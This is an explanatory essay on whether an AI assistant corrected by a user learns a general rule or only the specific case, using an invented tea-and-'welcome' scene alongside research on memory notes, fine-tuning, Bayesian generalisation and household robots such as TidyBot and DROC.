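# Whether a corrected AI assistant learns the general rule or only the specific case

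## What a correction is and where an assistant keeps it

A person corrects an AI assistant by telling it, after it has responded, what it should have done instead. Corrections are usually brief and about a single incident, so the assistant has to work out where else they apply. This is a version of an old problem in machine learning, where a system may learn the rule behind an example or only the example itself.

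An invented scene will serve as the illustration from here on. A household assistant brings its owner a cup of tea. She thanks it, it stays silent, and she says, "You should have said welcome." Over the following week the assistant might do any of these:

- answer "welcome" when this owner thanks it for tea, and at no other time;
- answer "welcome" when anyone thanks it for anything;
- say "welcome" after every remark that anyone makes;
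- say "welcome" to guests at the front door.

Each of these fits what happened in the kitchen. The last is possible because English speakers use the word both as a short form of "you're welcome" and as a greeting to someone who arrives.

The *scope* of a correction is the set of situations in which the person who gave it wants it to apply. Suppose the owner wants the assistant to say "welcome" whenever anyone in the house thanks it. The assistant *under-generalises* if it fails to apply the correction in some situations within the scope. If it answers only her thanks for tea, it has memorised the one example. It *over-generalises* if it applies the correction outside the scope, for example by saying "welcome" after every remark. An assistant can do both, as when it greets guests with "welcome" but says nothing when someone thanks it. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) similarly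 defines over-generalisation from an assistant's memory as acting on the memory in situations that the original interaction does not warrant.

Only the owner can say what S is, and another owner might define it differently. *Decision Context* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from corrections, lists this ambiguity among the main difficulties, since a failure on one subject may or may not carry over to others. It also notes that people attach qualifiers to their corrections, such as "for enterprise clients", which a system has to preserve when it generalises. The owner's sentence has no qualifier, so the assistant has to infer even "when someone thanks you" from the scene. Scope also includes time, since she may have meant that evening, while her parents were visiting, or every evening from then on. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that tries to settle this before storing a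 correction, by classing it as temporary, specific to a scenario, or long-term.

### Telling a rule from a memorised example

The next morning the owner thanks the assistant for tea again, and it says "welcome". She learns very little from this, because the assistant would give the same reply whether it had memorised the one case, learned to answer thanks, or learned to say "welcome" to everything. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) make the general point in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* that a model that reproduces a sequence from its training may have memorised it, or may be predicting it from regularities in the data.

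They got around this with a *held-out test*, a test on situations left out of the teaching. They made up a language in which a word from one class of fifty always comes directly before a word from another class of fifty. That allows 2,500 pairs, and each pair occurs only once in the whole dataset. They kept a tenth of the sentences for the test. The training data included the individual words of the test pairs in many other combinations, but never the pairs themselves. A model that does well on the test must have learned the relation between the two classes, because it can't have memorized the pairs.

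A test of a correction should include new situations where it applies and situations where it doesn't. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to train one sentence of feedback into a language model, sorts situations into three kinds. One of its examples is the instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. A request for a basic queue class in Python is *in-scope*, so the feedback applies. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is *near-scope* because it resembles the covered cases in wording or meaning, but the model should answer it as it did before. A question about the Haitian revolution is *out-of-scope* because it is unrelated to the feedback.

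The table below applies the same three kinds to the tea scene, again for an owner who wants a "welcome" whenever anyone thanks the assistant.

| New situation | Kind | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner thanks the assistant for finding her keys | In-scope | "Welcome" | It tied the lesson to tea |
| Her son thanks it for dimming the lights | In-scope | "Welcome" | It tied the lesson to the owner, or to tea |
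| The owner thanks her sister on the telephone | Near-scope | Silence | It reacts to the word "thanks", whoever is being addressed |
| She says "no, thanks" when it offers to close the window | Near-scope | Silence, and the window stays open | It reacts to the word "thanks", whatever the speaker means |
| A guest arrives at the front door | Near-scope | It announces the guest, as it did before | It learned the wrong use of "welcome" |
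| The owner asks what time it is | Out-of-scope | The time and nothing more | It adds "welcome" to everything |

The table omits the tea itself because the assistant already has the answer to that case. In the last four rows, the right answer is whatever the assistant would have done without the owner's correction, so a tester needs a record of its earlier behaviour for comparison.

The in-scope rows need to be scored separately from the others, because a combined total is misleading. An assistant that memorised only the owner's thanks for tea gets four of the six rows right, as does one that ignored the correction. An assistant that says "welcome" to everything gets two right. The total therefore makes the memorising assistant look like a much better learner, although it has learned nothing it can use in a new situation. A serious test would also need many situations of each kind. The son's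 thanks, for example, differ from the original scene in both the speaker and the favour, so a failure there wouldn't show which difference mattered.

### Four places to keep a correction

Where the assistant keeps the correction determines how long it lasts and who notices. Current assistants run on a language model, a program that computes its response from its *context*, the text it reads before it answers, and its *weights*, the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour in every conversation. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve AI systems through feedback in words, organises the field by when the feedback takes effect, because identical words can have quite different effects depending on when a system uses them.

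The simplest place to keep a correction is the context of the current conversation. The owner's words become part of the text that the model reads before its next reply, and the model itself does not change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares this text to a working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data. A correction kept only here is lost when the conversation ends, or earlier if the conversation outgrows the amount of text that the model can read at once.

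A *memory note* carries a correction into later sessions. The assistant, or the software around it, writes a piece of text in one session and adds it to the context of later ones, which also leaves the weights unchanged. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chat history, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat may not delete a memory that came from it. According to OpenAI, saved memories last until the user deletes them, whereas details that ChatGPT draws from past chats can change over time. Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* explains how users of its voice assistant can create, change and archive notes. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* says that if the assistant plays the wrong song called "Hello", Adele's instead of Lionel Richie's or the reverse, the user needs to correct it only once. This is the company's own claim about one narrow case,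 which is easy because the user has just named the song.

When an assistant keeps a correction as a note, the wording matters a good deal. The note "When someone thanks you, say 'welcome'" includes the condition that the owner left unspoken, which is missing from the shorter note "say 'welcome'". An assistant that follows the shorter note to the letter will over-generalise. A note also affects how the assistant treats everyone who talks to it while the note is loaded, which in a shared home may include children and visitors who never asked for it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how stored memories mislead AI agents, describes similar cases, in which an agent applies a memory that is valid for one user to other people or to a group decision. Whether that counts as an error in the tea scene depends on the owner. If she wants the assistant to answer everybody's thanks, it should apply her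 note to the guests too.

The third and fourth places are both in the weights, but they differ in the form of the lesson. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In fine-tuning on *demonstrations*, each example contains a prompt and the full desired response, such as the owner saying "thank you for the tea" and the assistant saying "welcome". Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the response y after the prompt x. Lowering this number makes the demonstrated response more likely. A model can also write the demonstrations. Stephan and colleagues describe a common technique, context distillation, in which a model first answers a range of prompts with the instruction in its context, and training then teaches it to give the same answers without the instruction.

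Training on *preferences* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. The owner's sentence supplies such a pair, because the silence she objected to is the worse response and "welcome" is the better one. A demonstration would have used only "welcome". Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, either directly from the pairs or through a *reward model*, a second model that learns from the pairs to score any response.

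In both kinds of training, the change lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model, and it affects everybody whose assistant runs on that copy of the weights. If a company fine-tuned a separate copy for one household, only that household would be affected, but if it trained the model that serves all its customers, one household's remark about tea could alter the replies every other household gets. Stephan and colleagues point out that neither demonstrations nor preference pairs constrain the model in contexts the data leaves out. Examples in which people thank the assistant and it says "welcome" therefore do nothing to stop it from saying "welcome" at the front door.

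A correction made in one conversation may also become a saved note, and later a small part of the training data for a model that millions of people use. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

### A rule and its exceptions

A neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models, can hold both a general rule and memorised examples. For instance, a language model forms "jumped" from "jump" by a general pattern, but it must have memorised "went" as the past tense of "go". An assistant could likewise learn to reply to thanks in general and memorise the exception that the grandfather, who naps in his chair, wants no reply.

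Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyzed a minimal version of this task mathematically in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each training example is a list of random numbers x with a label of +1 or −1. For a share 1−ε of the examples, a hidden rule sets the label to the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers in x. For the remaining share ε, a coin toss sets the label, which represents a fact or an exception that no rule could predict. The learner sees all the examples mixed together, without being told which are which. The researchers measure two errors: the share of new examples on which the learner departs from the rule, and the share of coin-toss labels it fails to recall. A linear model, which can only take a weighted sum, has to trade one error against the other, and no setting makes both reasonably low. Models with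 many more adjustable numbers than the task needs can use the spare capacity for the exceptions and keep the rule largely intact. For one standard method, the researchers derive the exact balance at which the model recalls every exception and applies the rule as well as that method can.

They also tested the idea on photographs. They labeled cats and dogs correctly but randomly labeled each of 1,228 cars, a fifth of the training set, as a cat or a dog. They trained a network, froze all but its final layer, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths on large weights. At the setting that best distinguished new cats from new dogs, a four-layer network still gave every car its assigned label, and a two-layer network did so for nearly every car. A network whose inner layers had never been trained failed to reproduce a substantial fraction of the car labels at its own best setting.

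This coexistence may not last, however. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used six-word sentences from a vocabulary of sixty words and measured how many bits a model needs to encode each sentence. The more probable the model finds a sentence, the fewer bits it needs. A model that guesses uniformly needs 35.44 bits. One that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences appeared in training, needs 20.93. If a model needs fewer than that for a training sentence, it must have stored something about that particular sentence. Early in training, the number of bits fell towards 20.93 for both training and held-out sentences in all three models, so the models learned the rule first. Over a million training steps, the smallest model stayed near that level. The two larger ones went below it on the training sentences and became worse on the held-out ones, the largest most of all.

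One possible reason for the difference is that the photographs contained exceptions that the network could get right only by storing them. The artificial language had no exceptions, so storing its sentences only made the network fit the training data more closely. Both experiments used small networks and thousands of examples, and neither involved a person correcting an assistant. For the tea scene, the number of examples matters most. With thousands of labels, a learner can find the rule because most of them obey it. The owner has given only one example, which could equally be an instance of a rule or an exception to some other rule. How the assistant interprets it depends on what it considered likely before she spoke, and a short probability calculation can show exactly how.

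## "You should have said welcome" as a problem of inference

Suppose the household and the assistant have 100 kinds of exchange. The owner thanking it for tea is one kind, and her son asking it the time is another. A rule for saying "welcome" is a list of the kinds that call for the word. Every list that includes the owner's thanks for tea fits her correction, and there are 2^99 such lists. Most of them are absurd, such as a rule to say "welcome" only for tea, lost keys and questions about the weather. A learner that only counted lists would learn nothing about the other 99 kinds, since each appears on exactly half of these lists.

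To carry a lesson from one case to another, a learner has to find some rules more plausible than others before the correction arrives. Bayes' rule combines those starting beliefs with the evidence. For a rule h and an example x,

P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) × P(h′)

where the sum runs over every rule h′ that the learner considers. P(h) is the *prior*, the probability that the learner gives the rule before seeing the example. P(x | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of getting this example if h is the right rule. The result, P(h | x), is the *posterior*, the probability of the rule once the learner has taken the example into account.

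### Three candidate rules

Suppose a learner considers only three rules. The first covers one kind of exchange, this owner's thanks for tea. The second covers any thanks to the assistant, which includes 10 kinds of exchange, and the third covers any remark at all, which includes 100. The learner starts with prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for these rules. The figures are invented to illustrate how the probabilities change.

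The likelihood depends on how the example came about. Under *strong sampling*, the teacher has a rule in mind and picks an example at random from those it covers. A rule that covers n kinds of exchange gives each of them a likelihood of 1/n. Under *weak sampling*, the example arises independently of the rule, and the teacher only reveals whether the rule covers it. Every rule that covers the example has the same likelihood, which we can set to 1, and every other rule has a likelihood of 0.

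With strong sampling, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the tea rule, 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.06 for any thanks, and 0.2 × 1/100 = 0.002 for any remark. Dividing each by their total, 0.262, gives probabilities of about 76%, 23% and 1%. The tea rule comes out most probable because, if the owner had meant any remark, it would be quite a coincidence that her one example was her own thanks for tea. The *size principle* is psychologists' name for this preference for the smallest rule that fits. With weak sampling there is no such coincidence, so the correction leaves the priors unchanged.

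Now a guest thanks the assistant for taking his coat, the assistant stays silent again, and the owner corrects it again. The tea rule doesn't cover this case, so its probability drops to zero. Under strong sampling, the likelihoods of independent examples multiply, so the likelihood of the two examples together is 1/10² under the "any thanks" rule and 1/100² under the "any remark" rule.

| | Owner's thanks for tea | Any thanks | Any remark |
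|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of exchange covered | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Before any correction | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| After the tea, strong sampling | 76.3% | 22.9% | 0.8% |
| After the tea, weak sampling | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| After the tea and the coat, strong sampling | 0% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| After the tea and the coat, weak sampling | 0% | 75% | 25% |

The learner decides what to do in a new situation by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that cover it. After the tea correction alone, the chance that the son's thanks for the lights calls for a "welcome" is 24% under strong sampling and 80% under weak sampling. Whether 24% is enough to justify speaking depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a rude silence is more than about three times as bad as a misplaced "welcome", the assistant should answer the boy even though the narrow rule is more likely.

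Variety matters more than repetition here. If the owner's second correction had also been about tea, strong sampling would have raised the probability of the tea rule to 97%, while weak sampling would still have left every probability unchanged. Neither result helps an owner who wants all thanks answered, whereas one different example, the coat, is enough.

### What the assistant already knows

Strong sampling gives the tea rule a tenfold advantage over "any thanks", because it covers a tenth as many kinds of exchange. The learner in the table initially considered "any thanks" three times as likely as the tea rule, so the first correction is enough to put the tea rule ahead. With priors of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the correction only reduces the lead of "any thanks" from 98 to 1 to 9.8 to 1. "Any thanks" then has a probability of about 91% after a single example, even though strong sampling is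 the assumption least favourable to it.

An assistant built on a language model probably starts closer to these second priors, since its training text contains many examples of people responding to thanks. It has little to learn from the owner about manners in general, but it lacks the information that she wants a machine to observe them.

The same prior is a disadvantage for an owner with unusual wishes. Suppose she wants an answer only when she says thanks for tea. Under strong sampling, three corrections about tea would raise the probability of the narrow rule to 91%. But she'll give only one, because after that the assistant answers all thanks, including hers for tea. It can discover that it has over-generalised only when somebody objects to a "welcome".

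### Corrections follow mistakes

Weak sampling fits this correction better than strong sampling does, because the owner was reacting to a silence, not choosing tea to illustrate a rule about thanks.

People act differently when they are teaching a task than when they are only doing it. Ho, Littman and colleagues compared the two in *Showing versus Doing* (2026), first presented at a conference in 2016. Participants moved across a board of coloured tiles. Those showing the task to a learner who would not know which colours were safe visited a greater variety of safe colours than those only doing it. They also retraced their steps 1.38 times on average, against 0.10, which helped to signal what was safe. A learner can infer more from examples chosen this carefully than from examples that nobody selected.

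Human learners adjust to the difference, though not reliably. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when they explicitly knew that the examples came from within the rule than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but even then not consistently. So an owner can't count on a listener, human or otherwise, to work out how she got her example.

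Weak sampling, however, ignores the exchanges that the owner lets pass, which are also evidence. Suppose the assistant stayed silent after five other remarks that week, none of them thanks, and she objected to none of the silences. Suppose also that, if she wanted a "welcome" after every remark, she would have objected half the time. The chance of her letting all five pass would then have been 1 in 32. A learner that assumes weak sampling but takes this into account lowers "any remark" from 20% to under 1% and puts "any thanks" at about 74%.

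A learner that receives only a file of corrections can't make this adjustment, because the file omits the exchanges to which nobody objected. Strong sampling would suit such a file if the assistant made mistakes evenly across everything the rule covers, since the corrections would then be a random draw from within the rule, but mistakes are seldom so even. If an assistant already answers most thanks and fails only when thanked for tea, its corrections will all be about tea, and a learner that assumes strong sampling will infer a rule about tea.

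### Near misses

So far the owner has only told the assistant where "welcome" belongs. Now suppose that she says "good morning", it replies "welcome", and she tells it not to. That excludes "any remark". If the learner has heard only this and the tea correction, "any thanks" has a probability of 75% under weak sampling but only 23% under strong sampling, because the objection is consistent with both "any thanks" and the tea rule. The correction about the guest's coat excludes the tea rule, so these two additional remarks together leave only "any thanks" under either assumption.

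The objection to "good morning" is a *near miss*, an example that falls outside the rule but closely resembles the examples inside it. This resemblance makes it useful. "Good morning" is a polite remark made to the assistant by the same person who thanks it, so the objection also rules out a broader rule such as "say 'welcome' to any courtesy". If she had told the assistant not to say "welcome" to the smoke alarm, she would have ruled out very little that it might plausibly have inferred.

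The idea comes from a program Patrick Winston wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for his thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. In *Lecture 15*, Winston (2010) explained it to students with three toy blocks that form an arch. The program turns the first arch into a network of relations in which two upright blocks support a third. The teacher then shows it the same blocks with the top one no longer resting on the uprights, and labels this as not an arch. The support relations are the only difference, so the program marks them as required. The teacher next shows a figure whose uprights touch, also labelled as not an arch, and the program marks touching as forbidden. When the teacher shows an arch with a red top instead of a white one, the program widens its description to allow either colour. When the top is a wedge, the program moves its description of the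 top one step up a hierarchy of shapes, from "brick" to "block".

Winston pointed out that the examples always generalised the description and the near misses always specialised it. The program learned something definite from each one, whereas a neural network might need thousands of trials.

This efficiency depends on two conditions that a household may not meet. The program already had the right vocabulary, with relations such as "supports" and "touches" built in, and the teacher made each near miss differ in only one respect. "Good morning" differs from the tea scene in several respects, since it involves no tea, no favour and a different time of day. An assistant that picked the wrong difference might learn never to say "welcome" in the morning. Owners also don't usually prepare a sequence of lessons. Stephan and colleagues have a language model write near-scope prompts, which provides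 the contrast without giving the user more work.

Winston also advised teachers to give only a reminder when a student slips on something he learned long ago, to explain when the mistake lies at the edge of what he knows, and to wait when it depends on material far ahead of him. "You should have said welcome" is a reminder, so it suits an assistant that has learned the custom but failed to apply it. One that never learned the custom would need an explanation.

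### Instructions and descriptions

The owner could have said "People expect thanks to be answered", which describes what people value without naming a particular reply. "Say 'welcome'" is an instruction to do a particular thing. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out when each form is more useful, using the example of an imaginary guide who advises people picking mushrooms.

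Each mushroom has a colour and a pattern, and its value is the sum of the values of the two. The guide knows these values, and the listener doesn't. An instruction names one of nine mushrooms to pick. A listener who takes it literally picks that mushroom wherever it is on offer and otherwise chooses at random. A description gives the value of one feature, for example that blue is worth −2, and the listener can use it on any patch with a blue mushroom in it. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. If the listener will make H choices in all, the guide weighs a remark by

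U = (1/H) × U(present) + (1 − 1/H) × U(future)

where U(present) is the reward that the remark brings on the patch in view and U(future) is the average reward on patches that may come later. When H is 1, only the present counts. When H is 4, the future has three quarters of the weight.

In simulations over all 84 possible starting patches of three mushrooms, instructions did best at a horizon of H = 1, reaching the highest possible average reward. Descriptions did better as H grew. In one simulated case, the guide steered the listener to a spotted red mushroom in the patch when the horizon was short. When the horizon was long enough, the guide instead described the value of green, even though nothing in the patch was green, because green mattered most for later choices. At short horizons, instructions have a larger advantage when there are more mushrooms to choose from, because one description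 is less likely to single out the best.

People make roughly the same choice. Sumers and colleagues analysed advice from 99 participants, who each picked an instruction or a description from menus for each of 28 tourists. They mostly chose instructions for tourists who would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions for tourists who would go on to other patches. All but three participants used both forms.

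Because of this pattern, the form of a remark is evidence of its scope. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that uses Bayes' rule to infer the guide's values and horizon together. Given an instruction, it infers that the guide was probably thinking of the present patch, so it generalises cautiously. It generalises more widely from a description. With the participants' actual remarks, it earned an average future reward of 0.94, compared with 0.79 for the literal listener and 0.83 and 0.91 for two listeners that each assumed a fixed horizon. Most of the gain came from interpreting instructions, because their literal meaning omits the most.

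A bare instruction is riskier in the tea scene than in the mushroom example. A mushroom is often missing from the next patch, which limits how far a literal listener can carry the instruction, but the assistant can say "welcome" at any moment. The owner also spoke after the moment had passed, whereas the guides spoke before the tourist chose. Her words could be of use mainly in future exchanges, so a listener that took her instruction as a sign of a short horizon would read her too narrowly.

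Descriptions, though, may not specify exactly what to do. An assistant that knows only that people expect a reply to thanks might say "my pleasure", but this owner asked for "welcome". The owner would do best to give both the word and the reason. Some developers have tried this combination in training by adding explanations to the examples.

Her sentence is also partly a demonstration, since it supplies the right reply for one situation. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compares teaching by demonstration with teaching by chat, and varies how much of the scene teacher and learner can both see. Teachers who demonstrated used similar strategies regardless of how much was visible to both, while those who chatted changed their language a great deal. Demonstration was robust but imprecise, because the learner still had to infer the reason for each action. Language was more precise when it succeeded, but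 it left gaps. Many teachers with a full shared view said at once that pink circles were the most valuable objects, and mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. The tea scene has a similar gap, since an owner who explains when to say "welcome" may not think to mention the situations where it would be wrong.

Task difficulty also matters. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), artificial agents developed their own ways of teaching one another. Those that taught by demonstration did better on easy tasks, but as the tasks became harder, their performance fell and that of the agents using language improved. Answering thanks seems easy at first, but each exception the owner adds, such as for the telephone, the sleeping grandfather or the guests, makes it harder and strengthens the case for putting the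 rule into words.

### How people grade a learning robot

These calculations all assume that the learner knows how its teacher produces feedback. But *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found with the card game Set that teachers who want exactly the same result can give feedback quite differently.

In Set, each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill. Three cards form a set if, on each feature, they are all alike or all different. Each board in the study had twelve cards and contained exactly one set. A robot pointed to three cards at a time, and 36 participants, who could see the right answer, scored each attempt from 1 to 10. They knew the robot would not learn during the session but that their scores would help train it later. The robot's attempts followed a fixed script, so everybody graded the same mistakes.

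Correct answers scored 9.87 on average and wrong ones 4.20, but participants disagreed about how to grade the wrong ones. Some gave credit for the number of cards that belonged to that board's solution, and others for the number of features on which the three cards obeyed the game's rules. These measures can differ, since three cards may satisfy the rules on three of the four features although none of them belongs to the solution. Scores depended significantly only on the features for seven participants, only on the cards for nine, and on both for the other 20. In effect, some people were grading closeness to the answer in this one case and others closeness to the general rule.

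Georgiou and colleagues then fitted a formula to each person's scores and used it to grade robot moves on ten million simulated boards, each cut to eight cards. They trained one neural network per person on these grades and tested whether it had learned the game on 1,000 new boards. The networks' accuracy ranged from 3.2% to 100% and averaged 62.9%. The teachers' familiarity with machine learning, AI or the game made no significant difference. However, only 12 of the 36 said they knew machine learning well or fairly well, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

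These networks started with no knowledge of the game and learned only from numbers, so the size of the spread may be different for an assistant that already understands language. But the ambiguity would remain, because the robot can't tell from a score of four out of ten whether it was close to the answer on that board or close to the rule. A few spoken words of correction could have made that clear.

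## Household robots corrected by their owners

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups built robots that learn from a few words or examples supplied by the person they work for. The groups stored the lesson as a written rule, in notes that the robot looks up later, or in the weights of the network that controls it. The language models these robots used have since been surpassed, but the experiments are still worth reading because two of them directly compare a general lesson with the example it came from.

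### TidyBot turns examples into a rule

People keep the same things in different places, such as shirts in a drawer or on a shelf, so a tidying robot can't rely on what is usual. In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), the user types a few example placements and a language model turns them into a rule.

The system first writes the user's examples as lines of computer code, because language models are trained on a lot of code and their answers in that form are easy to process. In the paper's illustration, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The code ends with an unfinished comment, "Summary", which the model completes with the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet. A second prompt gives the model this rule, some new objects and the list of places, but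 leaves out the user's examples. The model then puts black socks in the closet and a beige shirt in the drawer.

These four examples are well chosen because three are shirts that don't all go to the same place, so colour can explain the sorting but the type of garment can't. The dark purple shirt is a counterexample to the rule "shirts go in the drawer".

To test the method, Wu and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios, divided equally among living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five places to put things, with two example objects and two new objects for each place. That makes 672 example placements and 672 new ones. The researchers scored the two groups separately to distinguish memorisation from generalisation. The main results, with a version of GPT-3 as the language model, are below.

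| What determined the placement | New objects put in the right place |
|---|---|
| The model's common sense, with no examples from the user | 45.6% |
| The user's examples, with no written rule | 78.5% |
| The most similar example, as measured by the image-and-text network CLIP | 83.7% |
| A rule that the model wrote from the examples | 91.2% |
| A rule that a person wrote for the scenario | 97.5% |

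Given the same examples, the same model misplaced 21.5% of the new objects when it answered straight away and 8.8% when it wrote a rule first. Without the rule, its placements were generally sensible but often not what the user wanted. In the clothing illustration, it put the black and navy socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet. It sorted by type of garment, although the user had put a yellow shirt in the drawer.

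The advantage of the written rule may be smaller today. Wu and colleagues connect it to earlier findings that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering, and many current models do this without a special prompt.

The rule can also lead the model to misplace objects whose place the user has already stated. The model scored 91.8% on the example objects, so it got about one in twelve wrong. These errors were possible because it no longer had access to the examples. A robot could check for an exact example before applying the rule, which would also let the user record exceptions.

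Replacing the model's rule with a person's removed 6.3 of the 8.8 points of error, so most mistakes came from writing the rule rather than applying it. The most common fault was a summary that only listed the example objects, without generalising beyond them. An older version of GPT-3 was more prone to this. It put 84.1% of the example objects in the right place, but only 75.7% of the new ones. The model also sometimes generalised too far, merging a top drawer and a bottom drawer into "drawers" and losing the user's distinction between them.

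The researchers then put the system on a wheeled robot with one arm. Over eight scenarios, each with ten new objects and three runs, it put 85.0% of 240 objects in the right place. The language model chose the right place every time for the category it received. The failures occurred because the overhead camera didn't locate some objects, the image classifier misidentified others, and the arm sometimes failed to pick up or release an object.

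General categories also made the objects easier to recognise. The classifier was right for 95.5% of the photographs when it chose among the few categories in the rule, such as "clothing" and "fruit", but for only 70.7% when it chose among the names of the individual objects in the scenario.

Every new object in the benchmark belonged in one of the places the examples covered. The benchmark can therefore detect a rule that is too narrow, but it includes no objects the robot should leave alone, such as a toy a child is still playing with. TidyBot's users also give their examples before the robot starts, rather than interrupting it while it works.

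### DROC decides what to keep from a correction

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system designed around people interrupting a robot to correct it. DROC uses the language model GPT-4 to decide how to respond to a correction, what to remember from it and when to use that knowledge again.

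Suppose a person tells a one-armed robot to put the scissors in the top drawer, which is closed. The robot plans to pick up the scissors first, and the person interrupts: "You should open the drawer first." GPT-4 classifies this as a correction to the plan rather than to a movement, and writes a new plan that starts with opening the drawer. DROC also stores a constraint for future plans, that the robot can grasp only one thing at a time. The person never mentioned this constraint, but it is the reason the first plan would have failed, and it applies to many tasks that don't involve scissors or drawers. The literal instruction applies to fewer tasks, because a drawer that is already open doesn't need opening. DROC records the state of each object, so it can check whether a drawer is open.

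The robot now reaches for the drawer and misses the handle. The person says "move a little bit to the right", and then "a bit more". GPT-4 classifies both remarks as corrections to a movement. Before acting on each one, it decides whether the remark depends on the last interaction, the initial one or neither, and retrieves only the history it needs. "A bit more", for example, makes sense only with the previous remark. GPT-4 also has to work out whose right the person means. Zha and colleagues observed that people tend to give directions relative to the object, so "move forward a bit" means towards the drawer. For "a little bit", the system scales the movement to the size of the object.

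Once the drawer is open, GPT-4 reviews the whole exchange. It is prompted first to identify the kinds of knowledge that would be useful in similar tasks, and then to give the values. For a drawer, these are the gripper's position when it grasped the handle and the distance it pulled. DROC stores them under the name of the task. There is no need to keep "a bit more" as a lesson, since the successful grasp already includes the adjustment.

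When a new task arrives, GPT-4 selects the stored tasks whose names are similar in meaning. But two tasks can both be called opening a drawer when one drawer has a knob and the other has a horizontal handle, and a grasp that worked on the knob may fail on the handle. DROC therefore also compares images of the objects and uses the lesson from the object that looks most similar.

DROC can retrieve the robot's limits and the user's preferences for any task, because they are not tied to one kind of object. This works well for "the robot can only grasp one thing at a time", which is true for every task. It is riskier for a preference such as "the user prefers milk to coke", because the user may have meant it only for breakfast. GPT-4 would then have to recognize that the stored preference is broader than the user intended.

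Zha and colleagues tested how their system, DROC, handled movement corrections on five tabletop tasks, including opening drawers, putting tape in a drawer and hanging a cup on a rack. They repeated each task three times, changing details such as the object or its position after each round. Three of the researchers acted as users. They compared DROC with Code as Policies, an earlier system in which a language model writes the robot's control code and treats every correction as a new instruction. DROC needed less than half as many corrections as Code as Policies in the first round, and little or no correction after two rounds.

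DROC has no earlier lessons to draw on in the first round, so the gap there shows that it responds better to each correction, partly because it can work out what "a bit more" refers to. When the stored lessons were removed, the robot needed more corrections on variations of the same task. Lessons also carried over to other objects. The robot needed fewer corrections to put tape in a drawer when it could reuse what it had learned from putting scissors in one.

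The cup task comes closest to a near-scope test. The robot has to flip an upright cup before hanging it, but not an upside-down one. The store contained lessons about both, with cups of different colours as a distraction. A robot that retrieved the wrong lesson would over-generalise. The robot did worse when it did not compare images.

For corrections to plans, the researchers taught a lesson on one task and tested it on another. They compared DROC with a version that saved and retrieved the whole corrected plan without extracting anything general from it. Both versions responded to corrections in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of what each one remembered. The table gives the average number of corrections the robot still needed on the new task.

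| Kind of lesson | Example | With the general lesson | With only the saved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's preference | From putting scissors away to clearing the table: stationery goes in the white drawer | 0.5 | 1 |
| What is feasible | From one block-sorting task to another: blocks of the same colour go in the same drawer | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | From shoes to clothes: the same types of clothing go in the same place | 0 | 1.5 |
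| Facts about the scene | From a book to a DVD: the white shelf is full | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The general lesson did better in every category, as the written rule did in TidyBot. But the evidence here is much thinner, with seven pairs of tasks and three trials each. The researchers also designed every pair so that the lesson would apply to the second task, which means they didn't test whether the robot would ignore a lesson when it should.

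Some of these lessons are only temporarily true, such as "the white shelf is full," which stops being true when somebody takes a few books away. DROC prompts GPT-4 to update the state of objects after the robot completes a step, but that doesn't cover changes people make while the robot is idle.

### Yell At Your Robot and OLAF train on the corrections

A robot can look up which drawer to use in stored text, but stored text is less suited to a task such as working a sponge into a small plastic bag, where the right movement depends on what the cameras show from moment to moment. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead added the corrections to the robot's training data.

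Their two-armed robot runs on two neural networks. A *high-level policy* takes recent camera images and chooses a short command, such as "pick up the sponge". A *low-level policy* turns the command and the current images into movements. If the robot makes a mistake, the person stops it and says what to do, for example "move to the left". This instruction immediately replaces the high-level policy's command. The system also records the instruction with the images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption. Later, the researchers fine-tune the high-level policy on the original data and the recorded corrections, so that it learns to issue such commands itself. They don't change the low-level policy.

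The person's words therefore serve first as an instruction and later as training examples of what to say when the cameras show a similar scene. Nobody writes a rule, so the network has to infer from the images what made "move to the left" appropriate.

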